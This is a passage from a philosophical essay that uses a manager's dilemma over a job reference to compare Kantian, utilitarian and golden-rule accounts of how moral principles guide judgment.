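Her own account, which a review of *From Principles to Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes, starts from the fact that people never act on one principle at a time. Someone breaking bad news wants to be honest, to avoid crushing the other person's confidence, and to avoid using so many euphemisms that the message gets lost. Each aim rules out some ways of speaking, and together they leave far fewer options than any one would alone.

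This is probably the most useful of the four accounts for Mara, because she no longer has to decide which of her descriptions is the real one. She can look for an action that is acceptable under both. She could ask Tom whether she may explain the three months, or tell the employer that there was a difficult period which Tom should describe himself.

The reviewer agrees with most of this but thinks O'Neill separates noticing from acting too sharply. A person with bad news to break imagines different ways of saying it and considers whether she would come across as tactful or boorish. She looks at the scene as a spectator would, but the scene includes her own future act. The reviewer seems right, since Mara could hardly choose between two sentences without picturing the employer reading them.

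O'Neill's account is also less helpful when no option satisfies all the principles. If Tom refuses permission and the employer's form has only "yes" and "no" boxes, Mara has to set one consideration aside, and she cannot work out which by listing the principles again.

### Vaccarino Bremner on revising a maxim

Vaccarino Bremner gives an example of how a case can lead a person to revise her maxim. Marisol has dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and spends the evening talking excitedly about her own career opportunities. Her maxim is to share good news with a friend. It passes Kant's test, and Marisol may see it as part of being a good friend. But she hasn't noticed that Lamar is uncomfortable. If she does notice, she may realize that "bragging" is a better description of what she is doing. She then has a different maxim and a more definite idea of what friendship requires.

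New words can have the same effect on many people at once. Vaccarino Bremner describes how members of a women's collective at Cornell University compared their experiences and coined the term "sexual harassment". A woman who had thought of her behaviour as "poorly contained rage" could now describe it as fighting back against a harasser and judge it differently.

A sceptic could reply that the proposal explains how Marisol improves her maxim once she has noticed Lamar's discomfort, but her problem was that she didn't notice it. Vaccarino Bremner says that moral principles can help, since the idea of humanity might draw Marisol's attention to other people's feelings. But Marisol presumably had that idea all through dinner and still didn't notice. A person can also revise a maxim for the worse. Somebody who finds honesty inconvenient may conclude that he was only ever committed to "being honest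 with people who deserve it", and he too will feel that he has learned from experience.

The proposal also faces a historical objection because it relies on reflecting judgment, in which a person starts from the case and looks for a concept. Dunn reports that the scholar Adam Westra considers it anachronistic to read this idea into Kant's account of practical judgment, because Kant introduced the idea only later. This counts against the proposal as an interpretation of Kant, but it doesn't show that people can't revise maxims this way.

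### Dunn on types and particular acts

Dunn holds that we settle questions about types of act by reason and choose particular acts by judgment. He thinks this division answers the common charge that Kant's ethics is rigid. Even if lying is always wrong, someone who knows this usually still has to work out what to do instead. Kant wrote that the moral law prescribes maxims, not particular actions, and so leaves some latitude in how a person complies.

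The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner argues that applying a rule requires no separate power of judgment, because someone who properly understands the rule and recognizes that its conditions are met already knows what to do. His argument has some force for simple rules, but Mara finds it hard to recognize whether the conditions are met.

Anscombe's problem is more troublesome for Dunn. His division of labour works once reason has a type of act to assess, but Mara's letter belongs to one type that passes the test and another that fails it. Dunn also allows that people usually start with a particular act in mind and then look for a maxim that captures it. This is realistic, but when Mara looks for a maxim, she has two candidates. Dunn explains what judgment does after the test much more clearly than how it describes the act beforehand.

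None of these four philosophers offers a rule for choosing the description, and the regress argument suggests that no rule could fully settle the choice. People can therefore use the test well or badly, and Kant himself gave the most famous example of how it can go wrong.

### The lie to the murderer

In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant complained that a German philosopher considered it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether the friend he was pursuing had taken refuge in our house. Timmermann (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that Kant had never published this claim, and that the example was in common use long before him. But Kant accepted the challenge and defended the claim in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

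Kant assumes that the householder has to answer yes or no. Timmermann explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too, so he can't keep quiet. Kant argues that even here a lie wrongs humanity in general, because it helps to make people's statements less believable and so weakens every right that rests on a contract. He adds that a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie. If the friend has slipped out unseen, and the murderer believes the lie, leaves and kills him in the street, the householder is to blame for his death. If the householder tells the truth, neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the house. If they don't, and the friend dies, Kant calls the harm an accident.

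The householder in this essay cannot use his own judgment. He may notice the sword and his friend's terror, but neither can affect his answer, because the only description of his act that counts is "a lie". Kant even treats the wish to judge as a fault. He says that a man who "asks permission first to consider possible exceptions" is already a potential liar.

The essay is weaker evidence about Kant's ethics than its fame suggests. Timmermann classes it as philosophy of law and calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate". The theologian Johann David Michaelis had used the same argument in 1750. Kant also never states the householder's maxim, so he doesn't apply the universal law test. He relies instead on a ready-made rule against lying.

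In *The Right to Lie*, the American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to free Kant's theory from the implication that good people are powerless in the face of evil. Her argument assumes that the murderer hides his purpose and thinks the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. The lie would therefore still deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers, so its maxim passes Kant's test.

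This helps only if the murderer is hiding his purpose. *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) gives the example of a Nazi who knocks and asks whether the man at the upstairs window is a Jew. The Nazi is open about what he wants, so Korsgaard's argument doesn't seem to permit lying to him. Timmermann asks why people should be free to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one, and notes that in traditional versions the murderer waves his weapon about.

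The answer even depends on whether the maxim includes the verb "believe". According to *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Korsgaard needs the maxim to be "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer". The maxim "lie when you are addressing a murderer" fails Kant's test, and the paper argues that this is the one the liar acts on. It would be very strange if the friend's life depended on that difference. Nearly everyone who discusses the case is surer that the householder may lie than of any wording of his maxim, and they choose the wording to fit. This is reasonable, but it means they are using their judgment of the case to test the principle.

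### Eichmann's claim to have lived by Kant

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Hannah Arendt reported in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that he claimed to have lived his whole life by Kant's moral precepts. When a judge questioned him, he gave a roughly correct version of the categorical imperative. He then conceded that he had stopped living by it when he took on the Final Solution, and said he had no longer been master of his own actions.

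Arendt thought Eichmann had kept a distorted version of Kant's principle. He had substituted Hitler's will for the law that a person's own reason gives, and kept only Kant's idea that duty allows no exceptions. Eichmann had made two exceptions, for a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple in Vienna, and was still uncomfortable about them at his trial.

Arendt thought that Eichmann did not think, and above all that he could not think from anyone else's point of view, so she trusted judgment rather than rules. She called judgment "the most political of man's mental abilities", in a passage that Vaccarino Bremner quotes.

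Historians have since challenged Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth's research on the interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s suggests that he was a far more committed Nazi than Arendt believed, and his remarks about Kant may have been partly a performance for the court. If so, he is a poor example of someone misled by rules, but the danger Arendt described doesn't depend on him. An official who tests the maxim "I will carry out my government's orders" will find no obvious contradiction in it. If he tests "I will send people to their deaths because of their ancestry", he has to ask whether he could will a law under which others might do the same to him. Both maxims can describe the same acts, and the official will be much more comfortable testing the first.

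### The principle or its users

Kant's defenders are plainly right if they say that Eichmann misused the principle, since no version of the categorical imperative requires people to do whatever Hitler would approve of. They can also say that the principle didn't require Kant's answer about the murderer. Timmermann quotes an anonymous Kantian who considered the case before Kant did and concluded that one not only may but must lie. Timmermann also mentions that other Kantians disagreed. If followers of the same principle reached opposite answers, something other than the principle explains the difference.

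Much of what Kant wrote also leaves room for judgment. Dunn quotes the preface to the *Groundwork*, which says that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened by experience". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, from the same year as the essay on lying, Kant raises what he called casuistical questions about several strict duties and leaves them open. One is whether a person lies by ending a letter with "your obedient servant". Kant was less willing to consider exceptions. Constant had suggested that a principle which seems unworkable needs a "middle principle" to connect it to the case. Kant replied that middle principles may define more closely how a principle applies, but may never contain exceptions to it. This leaves no role for Aristotle's equitable person, who corrects a law when it gives the wrong result.

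The principle is still partly to blame, because it is easy to misuse, even for Kant. A person can test an incomplete maxim and get an answer that looks as definite as any other. Mara would see no contradiction in "keeping a confidence", and nothing in the procedure would make her notice that she had forgotten the people who phone for ambulances. Kant made this worse by telling readers that they needed no great insight to use the test.

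### Exceptions for oneself

The test works best when the description of the act is not in doubt. The man who makes the false promise knows that he is lying to get money, and he hasn't overlooked any feature of the situation. He wants to make this promise even though he doesn't think that people in general should make such promises.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant observes that when people violate a duty, they don't really will that their maxim become a universal law. They want the opposite to remain the law for everyone else, and they make an exception for themselves, or just for this once. He also thought people are good at finding arguments for such exceptions, because they would like their duties to suit their wishes. A person can catch herself making such an exception by asking what would happen if everyone acted as she plans to. She has to be willing to apply to herself what she already expects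 of others, but she doesn't need any new facts.

The question is useful even when an exception may be justified. Suppose Mara thinks she can leave out the three bad months because Tom's father was dying. She can ask whether she would accept the same omission from any manager, about any bereaved employee, including one she was about to hire. If she would, she can defend the omission as a policy for bereaved employees. If she would accept it only for Tom, whom she likes, his father's death was not her real reason.

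This gives the Flitcraft example a practical use. If a maxim passes Kant's test only after someone adds a name and a date, passing does not prove that the act is permissible, but the person who added those details can ask why she needed them. Some details do belong in a maxim, as the dying father probably does, and telling which ones takes judgment. If Mara's maxim passes only when it mentions how fond she is of Tom, she has good reason to rewrite the letter.

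## Utilitarianism as a standard and as a method of deciding

Mara can apply Kant's test without estimating what will happen to Tom or to the people who phone for ambulances, but under the principle of utility everything depends on those estimates. Act utilitarianism, the most direct form of the principle, holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as much overall wellbeing as anything else the person could have done. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains that this includes the wellbeing of every creature the act affects, however far away or long afterwards. Plato's dialogues still please or bore students, so the moral value of his writing them more than two thousand years ago isn't final yet. Only wellbeing counts, so a broken promise matters only if it leaves somebody better or worse off.

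Nobody can trace the effects of an act that far, and critics have often concluded that act utilitarianism is useless in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such critics fail to separate an account of what makes acts right from a decision procedure, the method a person actually uses to decide. Philosophers now usually call such an account a criterion of rightness, and it can be correct whether or not anyone thinks about it when deciding.

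*Act utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Eggleston's chapter, illustrates the difference with a gun whose sight is misaligned. The shooter succeeds if she hits the target, but to hit it she has to aim two feet to the right. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that only wellbeing makes acts right and still advise people not to think about total wellbeing when they decide.

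### Mara's sum

If Mara used the principle of utility as a decision procedure, she would compare the expected value of her options. To find an option's expected value, she would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a candid reference would mention the missed deadlines but not the reason for them. Tom would lose the job, which would lower his wellbeing by 40 units. If Mara leaves the deadlines out, he will get the job, but there is a 0.5% chance that he will fall behind at the emergency desk and patients will suffer 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from leaving them out is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 units, which is more than 40, so Mara should be candid.

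If the chance of harm is 0.3%, the expected loss from silence is only 30 units, so she should leave the deadlines out. The break-even point is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%.

The arithmetic is easy, but Mara had to supply every input, including the probability. Her answer depends on whether the risk is one in 200 or one in 333, and she has no records of how dispatchers perform after missing deadlines in an earlier job while a parent was dying. The figure also has to be the extra risk Tom brings compared with whoever would get the job instead. If she is fond of Tom, one in 333 will probably seem about right to her.

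She also needed a common unit for the two harms, and by putting the harm to patients at 10,000 and Tom's loss at 40, she assumed that the harm to patients was 250 times as bad. Eggleston notes that act utilitarians disagree about what wellbeing is, so they could disagree about this ratio even if they agreed on what would happen to everyone.

The break-even point also depends on whose wellbeing counts and how much weight it gets. Mara thought of Tom and the patients, but if Tom doesn't get the job, another applicant will, and a utilitarian has to count that person's gain as fully as Tom's loss. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) describes consequentialists who depart from strict utilitarianism by giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as Tom may be after his father's death.

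| Mara's assumption | Net loss from candour | Harm to patients | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Tom and the patients matter, and they count equally | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Another applicant gains 35 units by getting the job | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| The harm to patients is twice as bad | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Tom's loss counts double because he is badly off | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Her most serious omission was a third option, asking Tom's permission to explain the three months. Suppose he agrees, though losing some privacy harms him by 10 units. Suppose also that the employer hires him but has someone sit beside him at first, which cuts the risk to 0.1% and the expected harm to patients to 10 units. The total loss is 20 units, less than the loss from candour or silence on either of her original estimates.

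By the utilitarian's own standard, then, Mara would have acted wrongly whether she was candid or silent, even though her arithmetic was correct.

### Why utilitarians advise against calculating

Hooker thinks people should almost never make moral decisions by calculating expected values. They may not know their options, the possible results of each, or how likely and how good or bad those results would be. Finding out can take more effort than it is worth. For example, someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy will lose more time than the better bicycle could save.

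People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and they tend to underestimate how much their own plans will harm others. Hooker argues that since everybody knows this, people who expected one another to calculate would stop trusting one another. They would know that others might lie to them or steal from them whenever a biased calculation favoured it. Tom would probably not have told Mara about his father if he had expected her to recalculate whether to keep it to herself each time somebody asked.

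According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend a decision procedure made up mainly of familiar rules. Some forbid violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking, and others require people to look after their own children and friends. Another requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break one of the other rules.

This agreement with ordinary morality is suspiciously convenient for utilitarians. A commenter on the forum post warns that they have a motive to exaggerate it, because it makes their theory easier to accept. Which rules would do the most good is a hard factual question, and common sense may not have found the best ones. The case against constantly calculating consequences is much stronger than the case for any particular list of rules.

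### Mill's almanac

John Stuart Mill had already answered the complaint that people have no time to calculate before they act. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1861) compares moral rules to the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables used by sailors. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors don't work out the positions of the stars during a voyage, because they take the almanac to sea "ready calculated". Mill argues that people have likewise learned over the whole of human history what kinds of action tend to make people happy or miserable, and have stored the results in moral rules, so someone tempted to kill doesn't have to consider for the first time whether murder is bad for human happiness.

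Mill called these rules secondary principles and thought people could keep improving them. He held that people need to appeal to the principle of utility itself only when secondary principles conflict.

This is good advice for ordinary cases, but it helps Mara less. She is unsure what to do because keeping a confidence conflicts with being open with an employer who relies on her. Mill would therefore have her apply the principle of utility directly, and she would have to make the estimates that the almanac was meant to spare her.

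His remarks on truthfulness come closer to her problem. He allows exceptions to the rule against lying, chiefly when denying a fact is the only way to protect someone from great and undeserved harm. He adds that people should recognize such exceptions and define their limits, so that the exceptions don't weaken trust more than necessary. But Mara still has to decide whether losing a job is a great enough harm, and whether leaving something out of a reference amounts to denying it.

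### The archangel and the prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave a fuller account of when to follow rules and when to think again. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they look for a judgment about the exact situation that they could accept in the position of anyone involved. Hare argues that anyone who does this properly will reach the same judgments as an act utilitarian.

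Critical thinking can take account of every detail, but Hare thought people couldn't manage without the simpler principles. Without them, a person would be like a driver who had forgotten all his lessons and had to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Simple principles also protect people from their own self-serving reasoning. A person in trouble can easily "cook" his critical thinking, as Hare puts it, and decide that a lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anybody.

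Hare refuses to call these principles rules of thumb, because a navigator can depart from a rule of thumb without guilt, while a well-brought-up person feels bad about lying even when the lie is justified. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty as he does it. He says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. In this respect, people should not treat moral rules the way Mill's sailors treat their almanac.

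In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare illustrated the two levels with two imaginary characters. The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses", and can examine a new situation and all the consequences of each option at once. The prole can't think critically and depends entirely on intuitive principles. *Philosophers*, an online profile of Hare that quotes these descriptions, explains that real people can do both kinds of thinking and need both, though they aren't very good at the archangel's kind.

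A real person therefore has to know when to stop following a principle and start examining it. Conflicts between principles are the clearest signal, but Hare admits that a learned principle may be unsuitable in any new case, even if it doesn't conflict with another. His scheme explains why people need rules and why rules aren't enough, but it relies on judgment to move between the levels. A further rule about when to move wouldn't remove the need for judgment, because by Kant's regress, applying that rule would take judgment too.

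Hare, Bentham, Mill and Peter Singer all accepted a utilitarian standard but differed about how far to trust inherited rules. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, reports that Hare advised people to keep to the rule against adultery because too many of them would convince themselves that an affair served the greater good. Bentham, Mill and Singer were readier to reject the rules of their own societies.

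### Railton and the charge of alienation

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, thought that it did damage even when people reasoned well. Many people have commitments that give their lives shape and meaning, which he called ground projects. A utilitarian has to be willing to give up any of these if another course would do more good. *The Alienation Objection*, an entry in an online textbook on utilitarianism, raises the same worry about love and friendship. It applies Williams's famous phrase "one thought too many" to a person who consults an impersonal theory before helping someone he loves.

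Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, answers by separating two views. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people facing a choice should always try to work out which option will do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and it leaves open how people should think. Railton uses the term "sophisticated consequentialist" for someone who wants to live by the objective standard but isn't committed to any particular way of deciding.

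He compares such a person to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a coach's advice, the player concentrates on the game for its own sake, and he enjoys it more and wins more often. He still wants to win, and would give up the new approach if it made him play worse, but he no longer thinks about winning during a match.

Railton's example from ordinary life is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the people who need help more than Linda does, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He isn't thinking about the good of the world when he helps Linda, but he would try to live differently if he came to believe his way of life was morally indefensible.

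Cocking and Oakley (1995) think this doesn't remove the problem, because it lies in the dispositions that govern a consequentialist's relationships, not just in his day-to-day motives. Even if Juan never thinks about utility at home, his marriage depends on its passing a utilitarian test.

Railton replies that a commitment can have conditions and still be genuine, and that a person who never examines his commitments loses some of his autonomy. This is partly right, since most people would want a friend to end a friendship that required him to cover up a murder. But knowing that a friend would leave if he could do slightly more good elsewhere is less comforting. Tom might feel the same if he learned that Mara had kept his secret because she calculated that silence would do ten units more good.

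Railton's account still shows how a principle can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. Following it also takes a good deal of judgment, since a sophisticated consequentialist has to know when asking about the greater good would improve his decision and when it would only spoil what he is doing.

### A morality for the few

If the best decision procedure leaves utility out, perhaps most people would do better if they had never heard of the utilitarian criterion. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that utilitarians might sometimes have reason to keep their conclusions to themselves. Williams called this outlook, in which an elite knows the real reasons for the rules everyone else follows, "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

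Railton replies that a theory can be true even if believing it would be harmful. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people use a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory, but this wouldn't show that their criterion was false. He adds that anyone who insists that a true moral theory must be fit to announce publicly exempts one kind of act, announcing theories, from the consequentialist test.

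The reply succeeds as a defence of the criterion, but it doesn't help people who have only the rules. They can't correct a rule, as Aristotle's equitable person does, unless they know its purpose. If Mara's company told its managers to report every missed deadline but kept the reason secret, the managers couldn't recognize a case that the rule didn't suit, and the elite's judgment would replace their own.

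Hare could avoid the division between an elite and everyone else, because he thought that the same person should use both levels at different times. But Mara would then have to feel bound by a promise at one moment and regard keeping it as a useful habit at the next. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994), which discusses Williams's objections to Hare, considers whether a person might avoid contradiction by never having both thoughts clearly in mind at once, and calls this "a sort of mystification". Hare doesn't have to rely on that, because Mara can remember why it is useful to take promises seriously while she is taking one seriously, much as the tennis player knows why he has stopped thinking about the score.

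### When the rule and the criterion disagree

Hooker, himself a consequentialist, objects to the distinction between criterion and procedure. In his example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and nobody saw you. You follow the rule against lying, as act-consequentialists say you should, and tell her the truth. She is annoyed, and relations between you become tense. A lie would predictably have had better results, so by the act-consequentialist criterion you acted wrongly.

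Act-consequentialists reply that honesty can be the best policy even though a particular honest answer was wrong, and that whether anyone should be blamed for that answer depends on whether the blame would do any good. They say these three claims answer different questions. Hooker accepts that the claims are consistent but finds them extremely counterintuitive together, since they allow a person to deserve blame for following the procedure that the theory recommends.

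The awkwardness is easier to accept when the bad result was a surprise. If a doctor follows the best available guidelines and the patient has a reaction nobody could have foreseen, people readily say she decided well but the treatment turned out to be wrong. It is harder to accept in Hooker's example, because you knew at the time that the lie would have better results. Railton accepts it anyway. He thinks a person can act from the best dispositions she could have and still do something wrong.

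Hooker avoids the conflict by including rules in the criterion. On his view, rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if people generally accepted them. Telling your boss the truth is then both right and good policy. Railton objects that such a theory could require people to follow ideal rules when hardly anyone else does, with disastrous results. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters is meant to deal with such cases.

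Under that rule, Mara still has to decide whether a 0.5% chance of a patient's death, which would be a disaster, is enough to override a rule about confidences. Hooker admits that some of his rules are vague, and says that the limit on self-sacrifice has to be vague to be flexible. He is probably right, but people then have to use their own judgment to apply such rules.

### What the standard leaves undetermined

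Lyons argues in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism* that even with enough information, people would have to make value judgments before they had a utilitarian theory to apply. No ordinary observation, he says, can establish which consequences are valuable or what a person's welfare consists of. This is his reply to some utilitarians' claim that their theory settles moral disputes by appeal to facts.

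He also doubts that the basic utilitarian idea, that more welfare is better than less, picks out a single principle of right action. People can all follow act utilitarianism, which seems the obvious candidate, perfectly and still produce less welfare than they could have. In his example, Alice and Barbara sing together. The result is best when Alice sings high and Barbara low, and good but not best when they swap parts. If Barbara is already singing high, Alice does best to sing low, and Barbara does best to carry on. Each does as well as she can given what the other is doing, but they miss the best performance.

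References can work in the same way. If other managers all leave out bad spells, an employer who reads about three missed months will assume something dreadful, and Mara's candour will hurt Tom badly. If every manager mentions bad spells, her candour may hardly hurt him. Everyone might be better off with candid references, but while other managers stay silent, Mara may do the most good by staying silent too. Her figure of 40 units also depends on what other managers write.

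Useful character traits cause a similar problem. A firmly honest person will sometimes tell a truth that does harm, but may do more good over a lifetime than someone who is honest only when honesty is useful. A principle that captured the utilitarian idea might therefore have to take account of acts, rules and dispositions together. Lyons says that nobody knows how to combine them, and calls utilitarianism opaque for this reason. It may also be ambiguous, because there may be no single best combination.

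An act utilitarian can answer that she never claimed to have derived her principle from a vaguer idea and simply thinks it is true. Mill would answer that a standard which is hard to apply is still "better than none at all". He thought that people who recognize several independent duties have no common umpire when those duties conflict, and so tend to decide by their own wishes. Mara therefore has a real advantage, because she at least knows that Tom's loss and the patients' risk belong on the same scale. But a standard is less useful when the people applying it have to supply the information it needs, and Lyons shows how much utilitarians have to work out before they can apply theirs.

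### A calculator with an archangel's powers

Many of Mara's difficulties would disappear if she had a machine with all the information Hare's archangel has. It could show her how likely Tom was to fall behind, what other managers would write, and how everyone would feel about each possible letter. It would also identify the option of phoning Tom. Baron points out that people would still disagree about facts even if they all became utilitarians, and such a machine would end those disagreements.

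Act utilitarianism would also remove one difficulty that Mara had with Kant's test. Her silence would have the same consequences whether she called it "keeping a confidence" or "hiding a risk", so she wouldn't have to choose between the two descriptions.

She would still have to decide what to do with the facts. In an example from T. M. Scanlon that Eggleston retells, a man called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to free him. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching. According to act utilitarianism, they should wait if there are enough viewers. The archangel's machine could measure every viewer's enjoyment exactly, but Scanlon's objection doesn't depend on how much enjoyment there is.

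Hare would reply that Scanlon is relying on an intuition, and that intuitions come from people's upbringing and can't justify themselves. He thought that anyone who fully understood what everybody in a situation wanted, and was willing to make the same judgment whichever of them he was, would reach the utilitarian answer by logic alone. If he was right, an archangel would have no value judgments left to make.

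Baron identifies a weak point in this argument. Hare discusses a fanatic who thinks that heretics should burn, and that he should burn too if he were one. Hare says that the fanatic hasn't imagined the heretic's position vividly enough. Baron answers that the fanatic could apparently imagine it vividly and still disregard what he would want in that position. If that is possible, someone could have complete knowledge and be consistent without being a utilitarian.

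The machine would therefore take over the factual part of Mara's judgment, which is very large. It could do the rest only if somebody had already decided what wellbeing is and that only its total matters. A convinced utilitarian could decide this once and then let the machine handle every case. But accepting the standard would itself be a moral judgment, and cases like Jones's would give her reason to reconsider it.

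### When the principle helps

The forum post suggests that explicit calculation makes most sense for large decisions that people can make slowly and that don't involve personal relationships, such as how to spend a government budget or which charity to support. A good example is an ambulance service deciding how long new dispatchers should work under supervision. It can estimate the risks from records of thousands of calls without breaking anyone's confidence, and mistakes could lead to enough deaths to justify spending months on the decision.

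Mara can also use the principle of utility, provided she doesn't mistake her estimates for knowledge. Applying it leads her to consider patients she will never meet and the other applicant, whom she might otherwise have forgotten. The break-even point is also useful because it shows her that the choice between candour and silence depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.4%. She can't tell which it is, so she has a good reason to look for a third option.

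The principle replaces her judgment if she writes down 0.3%, sees that silence scores ten units higher and stops thinking. Her company could cause this on a larger scale by telling managers to leave out any problem with a risk below 0.4%. Managers could then follow the instruction and feel that they had considered everybody's welfare without ever thinking to phone Tom.

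## The golden rule and the work of imagination

The golden rule gives Mara a more direct reason to phone Tom than any calculation does. She only has to ask herself how she would want a former manager to treat her, and most people would want a call before the manager wrote anything about a dying parent. Anyone can use the rule without a theory or an estimate. Many philosophers distrust it because it is so simple. Kant dismissed it as trivial, and Kwame Anthony Appiah has called it "fool's gold", as McCullough (2019) reports in *The Golden Rule*.

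### How the literal rule fails

A person who follows the golden rule literally works out what she would like others to do to her and then does that to them. In *Man and Superman* (1903), George Bernard Shaw advised against this because other people's "tastes may not be the same". Tapper quotes Shaw's joke in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?* and calls this difference in tastes the most common objection to the rule. He adds that the objection is limited because people's tastes overlap a good deal, and hardly anyone wants to be robbed.

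People's circumstances differ too. Harry Gensler (2013), who wrote a book defending the rule, gives absurd examples in *Persia and the Golden Rule*. Under the rule, a patient who wants his doctor to remove his appendix would have to remove hers. A man with normal hearing who doesn't want his father to speak loudly to him would have to speak quietly to his father, even if his father is hard of hearing.

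Changing the golden rule to "do to others whatever they would like" would not work in general, because anyone could then get someone else's house just by wanting it. Walker and Walker, in *The Golden Rule Revisited*, think this version may suit medicine, where a patient's own wishes matter most in decisions about surgery or life support.

In a footnote to the *Groundwork* (4:430), Kant says that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue that the judge should let him go, since she wouldn't want to go to prison in his place. Kant adds that the rule doesn't cover duties to oneself. He also thinks it gives no basis for a duty to help others, since many people would gladly do without help if this excused them from giving any. The prosperous man in Kant's example, who refuses to help others, could therefore follow the golden rule even though his maxim fails Kant's own test.

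A workable golden rule can't ignore what others want, as the people in Shaw's joke do, but it also can't consider only what they want, as the criminal expects the judge to do.

### Gensler's four steps

Gensler's wording of the golden rule adds the condition "in the same situation". It forbids the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling to have it done to you in that person's situation.

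He illustrates it with a story from the Brothers Grimm. A family makes the grandfather eat alone because he spills his food, and when he breaks his bowl they buy him a cheap wooden one. Then the young grandson starts carving a bowl. He explains that it is for his parents to use when they are old and have to eat alone. They look sad and let the grandfather back to the table.

Gensler divides using the rule into four steps: know, imagine, test for consistency, and act. The parents first have to know how eating alone affects the grandfather. They then imagine themselves old, clumsy, and eating alone. Next they ask whether they would be willing to have their son treat them this way one day. They wouldn't be, so they change how they treat the grandfather.

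He derives the rule from two requirements. People should be conscientious, living by their own moral beliefs, and impartial, judging similar acts alike whoever is involved. If the parents are conscientious, they will make the grandfather eat alone only if they believe this is all right. If they are also impartial, they must believe it would be all right for someone to do the same to them in the same situation. Being conscientious, they must then be willing for that to happen. They are not willing, so they have broken at least one of the two requirements.

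The words "in the same situation" resolve the cases of the appendix and the father's hearing. They also cover tastes, so a waiter who hates broccoli imagines being a customer who likes it and has ordered it.

Gensler answers Kant's objection about the criminal by changing the question the judge asks. She should ask whether she is now willing for a court to jail her if she ever became a dangerous criminal, rather than what she would want if she were one. She can honestly say that she is willing. Likewise, a father can punish a two-year-old who keeps putting his fingers into electrical outlets, because the father is now willing for his own parents to have punished him in the same situation.

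This answers the criminal, but only because the judge already believes dangerous criminals belong in prison. A judge who believed the same about peaceful protesters could jail them with an equally clear conscience. Gensler accepts that people can satisfy the rule and still act wrongly. His example is Electra, who thinks severe electric shocks are pleasant and gives them to other people. She is consistent, because she is willing to receive them herself, but she has her facts wrong.

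Deciding what counts as the same situation also takes judgment. Gensler says that a person can imagine having all of the other person's characteristics, or only those she thinks "are or might be relevant", and that either approach works. But a son who has never noticed that his father is going deaf won't include deafness among the relevant ones. Imagining all of them would avoid this choice, but nobody knows everything about another person.

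### Hare's role reversal

Hare's two-level account of moral thinking leaves everyday decisions mostly to simple principles, but he proposed a more demanding exercise for the critical level. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he describes a man who wants to practise the trumpet next door to a lover of classical music. Although the trumpeter wouldn't mind the noise himself, he has to imagine hearing it with his neighbour's tastes and treat the neighbour's annoyance as if it were his own.

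Gensler's waiter does something similar, but Hare later went further. In *Moral Thinking* he argued that anyone who fully grasps how much another person wants something will want it just as much for himself, should he ever be in that person's position. He can then weigh the other person's wishes against his own as if both were his.

On this view the criminal's wish to stay out of prison counts in full, but so do the wishes of everyone he might attack. McCullough, defending Gensler, similarly says that the judge also has to consider the citizens who don't want a murderer back among them.

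The legal scholar Neil Duxbury examined several attempts to stop people who use the golden rule from projecting their own desires onto others, and judged Hare's the most successful. Hare's approach still doesn't settle which wishes deserve weight. Suppose the employer would love to know all about Tom's family, purely out of nosiness. If wishes count according to their strength, Mara has to give this one some weight, though most people would say it deserves none.

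### Tom, the employer and a patient

Mara can imagine herself in at least three people's places. As Tom, who wants the job and told her about his father in confidence, she would want her manager to leave out the three bad months, or at least to ask before explaining them. As the employer, she would want to know about the missed deadlines and the reason for them, since the number alone would mislead her. As a patient's daughter on the phone to the ambulance service, she would want the best dispatcher available and wouldn't care about Tom's privacy.

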